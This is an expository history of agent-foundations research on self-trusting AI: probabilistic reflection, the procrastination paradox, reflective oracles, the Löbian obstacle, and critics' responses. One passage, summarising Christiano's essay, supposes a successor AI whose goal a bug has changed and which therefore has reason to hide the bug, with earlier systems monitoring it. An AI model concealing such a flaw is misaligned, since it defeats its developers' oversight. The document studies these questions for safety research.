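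The researchers had wanted a probabilistic logic that gave R positive probability, perhaps indirectly, so that they could then condition on R by replacing each P(φ) with P(φ and R) divided by P(R). The new system would assign R probability 1, and they hoped to gain more reflective power by repeating the step. The result ruled out this plan because P(R) is 0, so even the first step would require dividing by zero.

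### Weaker principles

In the discussion of the result, one reader proposed a principle with a margin of error that might be consistent with it. If P('φ') lies between a and b, the reasoner is certain that it lies between a − ε and b + ε, for some fixed small number ε. A reply pointed out that if the reasoner also needs to be only more than 1 − ε sure of this, instead of certain, each single case already follows from outer reflection.

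Take ε = 0.01 and the interval from 0.6 to 0.7. Suppose the reasoner gives positive probability to the claim that P('φ') is in this interval but that it is at most 99 per cent sure of "P(φ) is between 0.59 and 0.71". Under outer reflection, a reasoner gives zero probability to any claim about itself that is wrong by more than a tiny amount, so the actual P(φ) must be between 0.6 and 0.7, inclusive. By outer reflection, the reasoner is then certain that P('φ') is between 0.59 and 0.71, and also certain that it is more than 99 per cent sure of this. This contradicts the supposition, so the reasoner must give the claim zero probability.

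The researchers, however, wanted a reasoner that is certain of a single statement covering every sentence and every interval. According to the same reply, Christiano had a proof that this is impossible when ε is small enough. The sketch that followed relies on a more elaborate liar sentence. An ordinary liar sentence pushes a single probability away from whatever value it has. The new one would use a function that moves every point by at least some fixed distance, but whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of any change in its input. No such function maps a finite-dimensional ball into itself, but there are examples in infinitely many dimensions. The sketch came with a request for somebody to check it, because it might rule out only a slightly stronger principle. Another reader asked whether ε could depend on the sentence. The answer was that this might work, but nobody had a good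 rule for choosing ε.

A weaker principle, which requires only that the reasoner's expectation of its own estimate equal the estimate, did better. If P(φ) is 0.7, outer reflection makes the reasoner certain that P('φ') is extremely close to 0.7. Under the weaker principle, it may think 0.6 and 0.8 equally likely, since they average to 0.7. Christiano had asked whether a system could satisfy such a principle and also be certain that it does. In December 2015, a colleague proved that one can.

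The proof uses the same fixed-point theorem as in 2013. For each candidate assignment F, it needs another assignment G that describes F and gives reflection a positive probability. Under the strict principle there is often no such G, because if F is not reflective, any assignment that describes it exactly must give reflection probability 0. If G only has to match F on average, it can put most of its weight on a reflective assignment near F and the rest on a counterweight, chosen so that the two average to F. The closer F is to being reflective, the less weight the counterweight needs. At the fixed point it needs none, and G gives reflection probability 1.

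An agent with this property could believe that its estimates are right on average, which is useful for calculating expected utility. But the principle sets no limit on how far off any one estimate may be.

### A button that nobody presses

The procrastination paradox is a different kind of problem because it affects agents that have self-trust, not agents that lack it. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent whose only goal is that somebody press a certain button, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing, and if it does nothing, it faces the same choice at the next step. It reasons that its next version will either press the button or have found a good argument that the button will still get pressed later. Either way the goal is met, so it concludes that it can safely do nothing now. Every later version reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

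This can happen even if no two versions rely on the same theory. Suppose agent 0 relies on theory T0, agent 1 on T1, and so on without end, and each theory proves that whatever the next one proves about the button is true. An agent presses the button unless it finds a proof that some later agent will. Agent 0 knows that agent 1 will either press or find a proof in T1 that some agent after it will press. T0 proves that such a proof would be correct, so it proves that a later agent will press, and agent 0 does nothing. The same reasoning applies to every other agent, so none of them presses the button, and every theory in the sequence proves something false.

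If all the agents shared a single theory, Löb's theorem would produce a contradiction. In an endless sequence of theories, each one can be free of contradictions and still be wrong about the world, like the theory in the 2013 draft that proves the false statement that set theory contains a contradiction.

Fallenstein's sequence of theories that prove only true things avoids the paradox because each theory proves the next one correct only for sentences about what holds at every time t. "Somebody presses the button at some time" does not have this form. An agent using this sequence can therefore trust its successor's proof that the world will never be destroyed, but not one that someone will eventually do a job.

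### The same paradox with probabilities

Fallenstein and Soares stress that the informal argument requires only enough trust in the successor's reasoning, however the agent works. They report that Christiano's system is subject to the paradox in almost the same form as proof-based systems. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2014), this finding comes from a brief technical report by Fallenstein, "Procrastination in probabilistic logic".

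A short version of the argument needs only coherence and outer reflection. All the agents share P. Each agent presses the button if it assigns a probability below 99 per cent to the sentence "some agent after me presses", and otherwise does nothing. Suppose some agent, say agent 5, assigns it a probability below 99 per cent.

1. If some agent after agent 6 presses, then some agent after agent 5 does. So the probability that some agent after agent 6 presses is also below 99 per cent.
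2. By outer reflection, P is certain of this. It also knows the rule the agents follow, so it is certain that agent 6 will press.
3. Agent 6 comes after agent 5. So the probability that some agent after agent 5 presses is 1, not below 99 per cent.

The same contradiction arises for any other agent. Every agent must therefore assign a probability of at least 99 per cent to the claim that a later agent will press the button, so none of them presses it.

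Raising the threshold doesn't help, because even if each agent presses unless it is completely certain that a later one will, the same three steps show that all of them are completely certain. The reader who had proposed the margin ε wanted to block this argument. With a margin, the second step would show only that P assigns a probability close to 1 to agent 6 pressing, and an agent that demanded more confidence might press the button itself.

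This mistake is much worse than the infinitesimal errors about the reasoner's own probabilities that Christiano had been willing to accept in 2013. The agents assign a probability of at least 99 per cent to a false statement about the world, and they fail at their only goal because of it. Each agent is confident only because later agents are confident. An agent that refused to rely on its successors' confidence in this way would press the button, but it would also give up some of the trust that the theorem was supposed to make possible.

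### Certain that somebody will, certain that no one in particular will

Suppose that the agents assign a probability above 99 per cent to "some agent presses". By outer reflection, P then assigns probability 1, for each particular agent, to that agent doing nothing. The probability that at least one of the first n agents presses is therefore 0 for every finite n, even though the probability that some agent presses is above 99 per cent.

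Ordinary probability theory forbids this through the rule of countable additivity, which says that the chance that at least one event in an endless list happens must be the limit of the chances that at least one of the first n happens. In this case that limit is 0. Logicians call the version of the rule for sentences the Gaifman condition. Christiano's system can break it because it depends on nonstandard models in which somebody presses the button, but only after infinitely many steps.

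The Munich philosopher Campbell-Moore raised this objection in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (2015). The paper credits Christiano and his co-authors with showing that the laws of probability are compatible with approximate self-knowledge, but says that their system "badly" fails the Gaifman condition. The example is again the sentence G, which is equivalent to "P('G') < 1" and to which P gives probability 1. If P('G') is below 1, then it is at most 1 − 1/n for some whole number n. P therefore gives probability 1 to the claim that such an n exists, but by outer reflection it gives probability 0 to "P('G') ≤ 1 − 1/n" for each particular n. The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb had pointed out the problem, and his own theory of self-referential probability has it too.

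Campbell-Moore does not think banning sentences like G would be a good answer, because people can produce them by accident in ordinary speech. A candidate for prime minister might say that he puts little credence in anything the next prime minister says today, without knowing that he will be the next prime minister.

Her own solution gives some sentences a range of probabilities instead of a single number. It starts from a set of possible worlds, each with a weight, and evaluates sentences in stages. Sentences that don't mention truth or probability come first, and the others follow once the sentences they depend on are settled. Some sentences are never settled. If a sentence is true in worlds with a third of the weight, false in another third and unsettled in the rest, its probability is between one third and two thirds. A liar sentence gets the range from 0 to 1.

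The theory satisfies a version of the Gaifman condition for ranges, provided that the weights on the worlds are countably additive. It also allows exact self-knowledge in the sense that if it is true that the probability of φ is at least a, then the reasoner is certain that it is. This rule does not apply to liar sentences, because neither the claim about the probability nor its negation counts as true.

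With probability ranges, however, the reasoner is no longer certain of every tautology, because the lower end of the range for "the liar sentence is true or it isn't" is 0. A range from 0 to 1 is also of little use to an agent that has to choose, because it doesn't determine the expected value of a bet.

Philosophers have kept looking for the right response. Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, argues that a rational agent should suspend judgment on a probabilistic liar. *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (2022) starts from the fact that theories of truth must reject either the principle that whatever is true is so or the rule that whatever is provable is true. According to the paper, this is a reason to be both worried and "cautiously hopeful" about a theory of probability.

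### Reflective oracles

Christiano's logic led to a simpler device, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) presented in *Reflective Oracles* as a foundation for game theory. A reflective oracle is an imaginary machine that programs can consult about other programs, including those that consult the same oracle. A program can ask it whether a given program's probability of outputting 1 is greater than some number p. The oracle answers yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller. If the two are equal, it may answer at random.

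Random answers prevent the contradiction that self-reference would otherwise cause, as the strict inequalities did in 2013. Consider a program that queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then outputs 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. If the probability were greater than one half, the oracle would always answer yes and the program would never output 1. If it were smaller, the program would always output 1. If it is exactly one half, the oracle can answer yes half of the time, so the program outputs 1 with probability one half, without contradiction.

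With such an oracle, the players in a game can be ordinary programs that reason about one another. A version of AIXI with this oracle can model a world that contains reasoners as powerful as itself. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) used this to show that certain learning agents that start without knowing their environment converge to approximate Nash equilibria. Its results are theoretical, but a computer can approximate them to any desired accuracy.

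The oracle doesn't prevent agents from procrastinating. In *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, each agent must press a button if the probability that a later agent will press it is below 1. Otherwise, the agent may press or not. Each agent has a program that computes whether that agent or a later one presses. The program outputs 1 if its agent presses or if the next agent's program outputs 1.

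Suppose one of these programs had a chance below 1 of outputting 1. It outputs 1 whenever the next program does, so the next program's chance would also be below 1. The first program's agent would then have to press, and the first program would output 1 for certain, which contradicts the assumption. So all the programs output 1 for certain, and all the agents are free to do nothing. The oracle's answers can therefore imply that somebody presses even if nobody does.

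One reader objected that the reasoning is simply a recursion without a base case, because each agent's belief depends on the next agent's and there is no last agent. If the universe is finite, or if the first agent gives its successors something that must run out, such as a countdown, somebody will press the button. Another reader doubted that real agents could keep leaving the button to their successors forever, and asked whether the problem came from trust or just from infinity. The best reply this reader had seen was that a human sees at once that they must press the button now, so a theory that misses this fails to capture how people reason about infinite situations.

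Fallenstein suggested avoiding the problem by restricting what agents can want, so that actions taken late enough make little difference. If pressing the button is worth 1 now and a tenth less with each step of delay, waiting is worth at most 0.9, however much an agent trusts its successors, so it presses at once. One participant was reluctant to give up goals without a deadline, and asked whether a wonderful civilization that eventually died out could ever last long enough to be almost as good as one that lasted forever.

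Neither reply resolves the original difficulty for an agent with an open-ended goal. One participant said that researchers could construct agents that do press the button, but that those agents lack the trust in successors that made the approach attractive.

Abram Demski, who has continued to work on tiling, raised a more basic objection in 2024. Reflective oracles gave agents that reason with probabilities a way to represent themselves, which they had lacked. But the oracles assume a kind of "prophecy", because they let a program look ahead to the output of any program, including itself. It is easy to trust someone whose every action you can foresee, so a tiling result based on reflective oracles would fail the Vingean principle.

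Demski regards Christiano's P as very similar. This P assigns probability 1 to every theorem of T, so an agent using it would know in advance what any successor's code will do, as long as the code finishes running.

### What a computer could approximate

No computer could run such an agent, because no algorithm can compute the P in the 2013 theorem. *Is logic epistemically appropriate?* adds that a computable distribution must put all of its probability on inconsistent outcomes.

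Researchers found a version as close to computable as these limits allow. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*, a post about joint work with the mathematician Sam Eisenstat, describes a P that a program could calculate if it had a halting oracle, a device that tells whether any given program will ever stop. Without the oracle, a program could still produce guesses that converge on each probability, but there would be no way to tell how close they were. This P also replaces the abstract symbol of 2013 with a definition, so the reasoner has beliefs about the procedure that produces its own probabilities.

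With an actual definition, T might prove things about the procedure that conflict with the required probabilities. The procedure therefore first searches for a proof in T that it will not behave in some particular way. If it found one, it would behave in that way. A consistent T can't contain such a proof, because T could also prove that the procedure had found it and done the opposite. So T doesn't rule out any finite pattern of behaviour, and the procedure can go on to calculate the probabilities.

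This trick leaves T with almost no information about the reasoner. The post concedes that this makes such a P less useful for its main potential purpose, letting a reflective agent reason concretely about itself. One reader was less worried, since the agent could learn about itself by conditioning on observations. This reader thought the key next step was a P that assigns positive probability to its own reflection principle, which would have to be weaker than the 2013 principle.

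The Gaifman condition is even harder to meet. Suppose that P satisfies it and gives probability 1 to every true statement about particular numbers. P must then give probability 1 to every true statement that begins "for every n", then to every true statement that begins "for every n there is an m", and so on through all the truths of arithmetic. By Tarski's theorem, no formula of arithmetic can define such a P, so even a halting oracle would not be enough to compute it. A reasoner that a computer can at least approximate must therefore have some failure of the kind that Campbell-Moore criticised.

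Will Sawin of Princeton and Demski, then at the University of Southern California, proved that even a more modest hope leads to trouble. They found the result at a MIRI workshop in July 2013, and MIRI released their report in December 2014. It concerns two kinds of sentence:

- A Π1 sentence has the form "for every n, such-and-such holds", where a computer can check each n. "Every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes" is an example.
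- A Π2 sentence has the form "for every n there is an m such that such-and-such holds". An example is "For every n there is a pair of primes above n that differ by 2."

A computable reasoner might revise its probabilities step by step as it checks more cases. It seems reasonable to require that its probability for each true Π1 sentence approach 1. Sawin and Demski proved that, given some plausible coherence conditions, a reasoner that meets this requirement will end up giving arbitrarily low probabilities to some short, true Π2 sentences.

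A liar sentence shows how this can happen. Let G be equivalent to "for every step, there is a later step at which the reasoner's probability for G is below 1 per cent", which is a Π2 sentence. Suppose that G is false. Then from some step on, the probability stays at or above 1 per cent. This is a true Π1 sentence about the reasoner's own calculations, so the reasoner becomes ever more certain of it. But it implies that G is false, so the probability of G must approach 0, contradicting the claim that it stays at or above 1 per cent. G is therefore true, and the probability that the reasoner settles on for it is at most 1 per cent. The same argument works with one in a million in place of 1 per cent.

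Both Π1 and Π2 sentences matter when an agent reasons about its successors. "The successor never does anything unsafe" is a Π1 sentence if a computer can check each step, and "The successor eventually deals with every request" is a Π2 sentence. The theorem doesn't show that the reasoner will doubt the sentence about requests, because the sentence G is about the reasoner itself. But it rules out a computable reasoner that learns every true Π1 generalisation from experience, stays coherent in the limit and never becomes confidently wrong about a Π2 sentence. Logical induction, the computable method of 2016, lacks the first of these properties because it doesn't become certain of every true Π1 sentence.

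### Proof as the best available model

In January 2015, almost two years after the probabilistic reflection theorem, Fallenstein and Soares reviewed the field in the MIRI report "Vingean Reflection", which still treated formal proof as the best available model of abstract reasoning. Christiano's P had shown that detailed self-knowledge can be consistent, but an agent with that P already knows every output of its successor, so it has no need to reason about the successor abstractly. An agent that relies on proof does need to reason abstractly, but it still faced the Löbian obstacle.

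## Critics who doubted that the obstacle mattered, 2013 to 2021

While MIRI's researchers were finding the limits of probabilistic reflection, other people doubted that there had been much of a problem. Their doubts combined two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is a mathematical claim that a reasoner who uses probabilities instead of proofs escapes the obstacle, and it takes a theorem or a worked-out design to establish it. The second is that practical AI systems would never meet the obstacle, because they won't make decisions by proving theorems. This is a forecast about engineering, and it could come true even if every proposed probabilistic system turned out to be useless.

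### Human self-prediction and program analysis

Both claims came up in late 2013 in the comments on *the inefficiency of theoretical discovery*, a post by Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director. He listed ideas that scholars could have had decades earlier, including Christiano's probabilistic logic. Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student with experience in AI and program verification, replied that Christiano's result was interesting but that MIRI had oversold it.

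Steinhardt thought that MIRI had not considered the problem concretely enough. He said that humans predict their own future behaviour well enough despite Löb's theorem, and that he had seen no argument that AI systems would be different. He added that researchers in program analysis, who write software that checks other software, routinely prove facts about what programs will do, even though no method can answer such questions for every program.

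Christiano agreed that Muehlhauser had overstated the result's significance but thought Steinhardt had missed the point. Nobody had a formal framework that could capture the thought "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality". People plainly reason this way, but that doesn't explain how. He called his own work on the question plausibly but not obviously significant. Muehlhauser also quoted Christiano's earlier remark that nobody believed the world would end because someone had built an AI that couldn't handle the obstacle. The obstacle was valuable as a precisely stated problem that existing techniques could not solve.

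Steinhardt answered that Gödel's and Löb's theorems were an odd place to start, because human reasoning seemed so far from any trouble with them. Another participant said more bluntly that people predict themselves by extrapolating from experience and an AI could do the same with ad hoc statistical methods, so it was unclear why anyone should care about the obstacle. Both were making the forecast about engineering, and neither offered the formal framework that Christiano had said was missing.

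Steinhardt made a more technical argument from the example of program analysis. An analysis tool takes a program and a requirement, such as "never reads memory before allocating it". It proves that the program meets the requirement, finds a case where it doesn't, or gives up. To avoid questions that no method can settle, the tool checks a stricter condition than the requirement itself, so it fails to approve some good programs but never approves a bad one. Steinhardt suggested that a self-modifying AI could use such a tool to check its proposed modifications, and try a different one whenever the tool gave up.

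One participant, who wrote a checker of this kind, explained that it never runs into Löb's theorem because its programmer decides in advance what form the proofs will take, and it never has to assert that everything it proves is true. An AI that designs successors, by contrast, would need to find new kinds of proof and rely on its successors' proofs. In 2013, the same participant hoped that Christiano's approach might eventually lead to a general reasoner that has confidence in itself and that people understand well enough to program.

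### If every modification comes with a proof

Steinhardt then proposed a design in which a program may replace the function that chooses its actions if, from some time on, the new function always achieves higher utility than the old one would have. The program can't check this condition for every possible function, but it can restrict itself to functions that are easy to check. For example, it could divide the states of the world into finitely many groups and list every move between groups that the new function might cause. Checking the condition then becomes a question about a finite diagram, which a computer can always answer. If this method was too weak, Steinhardt added, the program could require a proof that each proposed modification was safe. It would miss safe modifications that have no such proof, but he didn't consider this a serious restriction.

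Benja Fallenstein replied that MIRI's work starts from this requirement, and that its researchers were not worried about safe modifications that lack proofs. An outside observer will trust Steinhardt's program because it changes itself only when it has a proof, and what it proves is true. Fallenstein pointed out that Steinhardt used this argument himself but would not let the program use it.

Another participant asked whether an AI with a safety module would approve a change as small as replacing a slow sorting routine with a faster one. The AI can prove that both routines put any list in the same order. That may be enough if it only has to show that the new program will make the same choices as the old one. If it has to prove that the new program is safe, it must also consider every later modification that the new program might accept. The difficulty is that this requires inferring "b is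 safe" from "T proves that b is safe".

Steinhardt's finite diagrams avoid the difficulty by limiting what the new program can do, without relying on that program's reasoning. Fallenstein doubted that such methods could cover a long line of successors. Suppose each AI builds the next, up to a millionth that uses design principles the first cannot understand. The first AI can't analyse the millionth's code, so it has to argue that the millionth is safe because the AI before it builds only safe AIs, which is true because the one before that builds only safe AIs, and so on. This argument relies on the reasoning of every AI in the line.

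Fallenstein was right that Steinhardt's proof requirement does not avoid the obstacle, because an agent that demands a safety proof for every modification is essentially the agent in Yudkowsky's 2013 draft. But this doesn't show that anyone will build such an agent. Steinhardt wanted concrete examples, and said that all those he knew from AI and program verification suggested that the obstacle didn't matter. Fallenstein could offer toy models, but not a real self-modifying general AI that faces the obstacle, because nobody knew how to write any general AI.

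### Billions of changes, or tens

Fallenstein expected real AI systems to use proofs because they would need to be very confident in the changes they made to themselves. For example, a computer emulation of Steinhardt's brain might try to become superintelligent while keeping his values, by making billions of mostly small changes to itself. Either one of the changes would go wrong, or the emulation would work out how sure it had to be of each one, realise that ordinary reasoning couldn't make it that sure, and stop. Formal proof was the only way Fallenstein knew to become confident enough in most of the changes.

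If failures are independent, a 99 per cent chance that none of a billion self-modifications goes wrong requires the risk for each to be no more than about one in a hundred billion.

Fallenstein thought ordinary human reasoning was too unreliable for an AI that rewrites itself, but did not think Löb's theorem applies to human reasoning. Fallenstein therefore guessed that Steinhardt expected to find reasoning close enough to a human's to avoid the theorem but safe enough for such an AI. Steinhardt said this was essentially right. Fallenstein thought it possible, but not very likely, that such reasoning would work. By this point, the two disagreed mainly about how reliable reasoning can become without proof.

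Christiano, whose theorem had started the probabilistic approach, took a position close to Steinhardt's in his blog essay *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*. Suppose that an agent, A, shares our values and can estimate any empirical or mathematical quantity as well as we can. When A considers whether to build another agent, B, the expected value of a future that contains B is just one more quantity to estimate. If B has the same goals as A, its existence will tend to be good, and A should be able to see this as well as we can. A doesn't need a special principle that its own beliefs, or B's, are true.

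Christiano concluded that stable self-improvement is a special case of making decisions under logical uncertainty. He thought researchers would probably solve it on the way to human-level AI, and that if they didn't, they could safely leave it to a human-level AI. He preferred to work on other safety problems.

The argument depends heavily on its assumptions about A. An agent that can already estimate the value of a successor as capable as itself has the ability that the obstacle seemed to rule out, and Christiano did not explain how to build such an agent. This didn't trouble him, because he expected anyone who builds human-level AI to need a good estimator anyway. His argument is less reassuring to someone who wants to know, before running an AI, whether its estimates of its successors will be good.

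Christiano then considered three reasons for working on the problem anyway. The first was that self-modification might require high confidence. An AI with accurate beliefs and our values would not be reckless, since it would weigh reliability against efficiency as we would want it to. But it might rightly refuse risky changes and so fall behind competitors who cared less about safety. Christiano replied that a human-level AI would be as good as people at making systems reliable, so the only question was how much it would help to do some of this work in advance. He thought it would not help much.

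He also considered it misleading to talk about billions of changes, and wrote that in the most extreme case we should think about tens. He argued that a substantial software change might make an AI 30 per cent more efficient, and ten such changes would make it more than 13 times as efficient. By then the AI would be so much better at designing AI that the earlier work would be obsolete. Developers could save up small changes until together they brought a 30 per cent improvement, which would slow them down by less than a quarter. Each batch would contain many changes, but their failures would be closely related, so the risks would not simply add up.

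With ten batches, each can carry a risk of about one in a thousand and still leave a 99 per cent chance of complete success. That is a hundred million times the risk allowed for each of a billion separate changes. But the ten batches cover only the steps before today's work becomes obsolete. More successors follow, and Christiano left those later steps to AI systems that would be much better than people at judging them. He was therefore addressing what human researchers need to do now, while Fallenstein was asking how the last AI in the line could be safe.

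Christiano expected ordinary engineering to be enough for the early steps. The most dangerous bug would leave a program behaving almost exactly as intended but change its goal, giving the new AI a reason to hide the bug. He thought developers could avoid this kind of bug much more easily than bugs in general. Earlier versions of the system could monitor their successors, and an unexpected situation was unlikely to make several supervising systems fail at once.

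The second reason for working on the problem was that designers might leave out some pattern of reasoning that people accept. The first AI would consider this pattern a mistake and build successors that also rejected it, so the gap might become permanent. Christiano was sceptical, because an agent that wants accurate predictions will adopt whatever patterns of reasoning produce them. It can learn to rely on arithmetic just as it learns to rely on the laws of nature. Humans have no axiom that they are trustworthy either, and they trust themselves to the extent that experience has shown them to be reliable.

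The third reason was that self-reference is a useful test case for theories of logical uncertainty. Christiano agreed but would have approached it differently. He thought an agent should treat its own judgments like those of a wise colleague, which are strong evidence but can still be overturned by new information. In the 2013 system, the sentence "I give this sentence a probability below 50 per cent" has to have a probability of exactly one half. In the essay, an agent that learns it has given the sentence 49 per cent changes its mind and starts to believe it. This works only if the sentence refers to the agent's earlier probability, because otherwise the new belief would make it false.

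Christiano acknowledged that it was still unclear how an agent learns that a source is trustworthy and what kind of framework could express this knowledge. He had described much the same gap to Steinhardt in 2013. He now thought researchers should approach it by studying how agents learn from evidence, and he saw little promise in techniques for "licensing" successors if those techniques did not also improve an agent's predictions.

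### The review of 2016

In 2016, Open Philanthropy organised an unusually thorough review of MIRI's recent research while considering a grant to MIRI. The twelve reviewers were eight outside academics (seven computer science professors and a graduate student) and four of Open Philanthropy's own technical advisers: Christiano, Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Open Philanthropy published anonymous reviews of three papers.

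Only one of the three papers was about systems that reason about themselves, and one outside academic and two advisers reviewed it, so this was not a verdict by twelve experts on MIRI's approach. The advisers came from a group of four that included Steinhardt and Christiano, so their opinions can't be treated as independent of the earlier debate.

"Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" (2015), by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, presents software for HOL, a logic that computer programs use to check mathematical proofs. The software automatically proves, inside HOL, that the conclusions of a copy of HOL are true. Each layer of trust requires assuming that one more enormous infinite set of a certain kind exists, so if the copy needs n of these sets for its proofs, the system that proves its conclusions true needs n + 1. This resembles the chain of Ann, Bob and Carol.

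The outside reviewer of this paper assessed it favourably in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). As far as the reviewer knew, no one had previously built such a tower to any chosen depth in a general-purpose logic, and only about 20 people in the world had the background to start a project like it. But the paper included no example of software that updates itself, and apparently no working proof checker inside HOL, which such software would need.

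Both advisers doubted that the obstacle mattered for practical AI, but for different reasons. The first thought that there was room for real disagreement, and that anyone who considered the case closed had probably not engaged seriously with MIRI's argument. Still, after considering the problem independently and in detail, this adviser agreed with Christiano's essay. The adviser thought the obstacle was probably no issue for probabilistic reasoners that judge their own reliability by the kinds of evidence humans use. The adviser also thought people were unlikely to understand the reasoning of practical AI systems well enough to prove much about them, so developers would probably have to train systems to reason well and then learn from experience how reliable they were. In this adviser's view, either the mathematical claim or the forecast could make the research irrelevant.

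The second adviser relied almost entirely on the forecast that future agents would reason by rules of thumb and use logic where it helped, so a problem about theorem provers would probably not affect them. Even for an AI that did rely on proofs, the adviser saw easier solutions. Developers could add enough reflection axioms for any finite number of generations, or build the AI in modules and let it improve some of them as long as they kept certain fairly weak properties. The adviser considered the paper the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but less promising than usual as safety research.

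Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, agreed with most of what the first adviser had written. He too thought that principled probabilistic reasoning would probably not run into the same problems, partly because humans more or less trust themselves most of the time. MIRI wanted to turn this intuition into mathematics, and he cited its forthcoming paper on logical induction as recent progress. MIRI's director and one of its critics therefore both expected the mathematical claim to be true, though neither thought it had been proved.

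Soares and the advisers disagreed about what to do in the meantime. Soares thought that without a principled understanding of how smarter-than-human AI reasons, aligning it would be much harder than the advisers supposed. He also thought basic research had a better chance of changing which kind of powerful AI people would build first.

His answer to the second adviser was that rules of thumb don't avoid the problem if they approximate a method that doesn't work. Self-reference causes trouble outside logic too, and the designers of an AI that reasons about itself need to know which kinds of self-reference are reliable. This argument is persuasive if practical systems do approximate some ideal method of reasoning, but less so to someone who, like the first adviser, expects training to produce systems whose reliability has to be tested by experiment.

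Soares admitted that finite stacks of reflection axioms help "in a sense". Designers who only wanted to run an agent that reasons in arithmetic could pick a large number of generations and be done. But MIRI's researchers weren't planning to do this. They were trying to design a safe AI in theory, even with a computer the size of Jupiter, and looking for problems that they couldn't solve in principle. The best available models of abstract reasoning couldn't handle self-reference. Soares thought this was because researchers didn't understand something about reasoning, and that a tall stack of axioms would work around the failure without explaining it. He wrote that MIRI had also tried a modular approach and quickly found that it didn't help, but he gave no details.

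This defence does not depend on anyone building an agent that acts only on proofs, but it is harder for an outsider to assess. Soares wrote that choosing which unexplained problem to pursue is a matter of mathematical intuition, which is very difficult to pass on. He hoped that MIRI's record of solving or failing to solve such problems would eventually allow a more objective judgment.

The other two published papers were about logical uncertainty, and their reviews are more relevant to the claim that probability solves the problem. One described a way to assign probabilities that respect logical relations between statements. For example, the probabilities of two statements known to exclude each other add up to at most 1, even before anyone knows whether either is true. The other gave a method for learning from patterns, such as how often each digit occurs in pi. Reviewers objected that both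 methods guaranteed good results only in the limit of unlimited computation. One adviser pointed out that a system could meet the first paper's standard and still be certain of something it hadn't proved, as long as it would correct the mistake after more computation.

Soares replied that earlier theories of ideal reasoning were not computable at all, so even an extremely slow method was progress. He agreed that neither paper was very compelling by itself, and thought the interesting discovery was that the simplest ways of achieving the two goals didn't work together. MIRI had not yet written up logical induction, which combined the two goals, so Open Philanthropy had reviews of it only from Christiano and its own programme officer, Daniel Dewey. The published reviews therefore do not assess MIRI's strongest evidence for the probabilistic approach.

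Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress on this research agenda and that the agenda had little potential to reduce risks from advanced AI compared with other work it might support. It called the second conclusion particularly tentative. Its advisers agreed most strongly that the research was unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Christiano, who had thought about these topics the longest, tended to be the most optimistic of the four.

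### Dewey's estimate

Dewey had spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research, and in 2017 he published his assessment of what MIRI called "highly reliable agent design". This includes how an agent can trust a successor without simulating it, along with logical uncertainty, decision theory and how to reason about a world that contains the reasoner. He estimated about a 20 per cent chance that this research, once mature, would significantly help people build aligned AI if there were little other research on alignment. Taking the alternatives into account, he put the chance at about 10 per cent, which he thought should guide decisions.

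He had found no case in which a complete set of axioms for an AI system had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in it. AIXI was the obvious candidate, but the most he had heard in its favour was that two accomplished machine-learning researchers found it a useful source of inspiration. Few AI researchers had become strong advocates of the work, although several had taken up other topics MIRI had proposed, such as corrigibility, the problem of building an AI that lets people correct it. He also thought it more promising to train AI systems directly to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of.

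Dewey was cautious about drawing conclusions from other researchers' lack of interest, because few philosophers had taken up MIRI's work on decision theory, which he believed was a significant advance in philosophy. In this case, though, the reviewers had generally described the papers accurately and praised some of them, which suggested that they had understood the work. Thoughtful people at MIRI disagreed with him, and he thought it would be a mistake to put the chance that they were closer to the truth as low as 1 per cent.

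None of Dewey's main reasons concerns Löb's theorem. They would have been just as strong if probabilistic reflection had solved the problem completely, because a perfect theory of self-trust might still not apply to the systems people build. So his low estimate is not evidence that the 2013 theorem or logical induction failed at what it was meant to do.

Soares replied that MIRI expected a better basic understanding of reasoning to help with many kinds of failure at once, and did not expect each research problem to prevent one particular kind. He added that the code of an advanced AI need not be literally bug-free or proven safe to be worth running. Fallenstein had made a much stronger demand in 2013, when the case for studying the obstacle rested on an AI that would need formal proofs for most of its changes.

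### Giving up the demand for proof

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, a 2021 post by a newcomer to AI safety, accepted Löb's theorem and the proofs in the 2013 draft, but rejected the idea that an agent has to prove its reasoning sound before trusting it.

A formal logic consists of symbols and rules for manipulating them. The rules alone can't guarantee true conclusions, because truth also depends on what the symbols refer to. For example, a chess program that doesn't know about castling may reason flawlessly from the rules it has and still be wrong about the game. The author compared this with David Hume's problem of induction, the observation that logic alone can't justify our expectations about the world. Every agent that acts on its reasoning must therefore believe, without proof, that its logic fits its surroundings.

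The author argued that an agent with this belief about its own proofs should extend it to anyone else's proofs in the same logic. It could then delegate work to a more powerful subordinate and accept the results. The belief must stay outside the logic, because a logic that included its own soundness as an axiom would be inconsistent. The agent would hold the belief with less than certainty, test it against experience and revise it when it failed.

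A commenter objected that this rebuilds the old chain. Let L be the agent's logic, and let L' be L plus the belief that L is sound. The agent itself uses L', so it can trust agents that use only L, but it has no reason to trust one that uses L'. Ann has the same problem, since she can approve Bob only if he assumes less than she does.

The author answered that the subordinate's beliefs don't matter as long as it acts only on valid proofs in L. The commenter compared this to giving the subordinate a lobotomy, because the subordinate could then do less than the agent that built it. If the first agent had to follow the same restriction, it could not prove in L that delegating was a good idea, and the obstacle would return. The commenter thought a solution had to let an agent decide to delegate an important task.

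The two also disagreed about the word "trust". The author thought any definition under which an agent can't trust itself must be faulty, and treated whether a subordinate will act as promised as a separate problem. The commenter wanted to know what the agent would do differently, and repeatedly asked for a design. The author replied that both agents may hold the larger set of beliefs, L', but accept only proofs in L. This still doesn't explain how the unproved belief affects the decision to build a successor. The agent in the 2013 draft already relies on its own proofs without proving them sound, and gets stuck only when it has to approve a successor, so a solution has to give it another rule for that decision.

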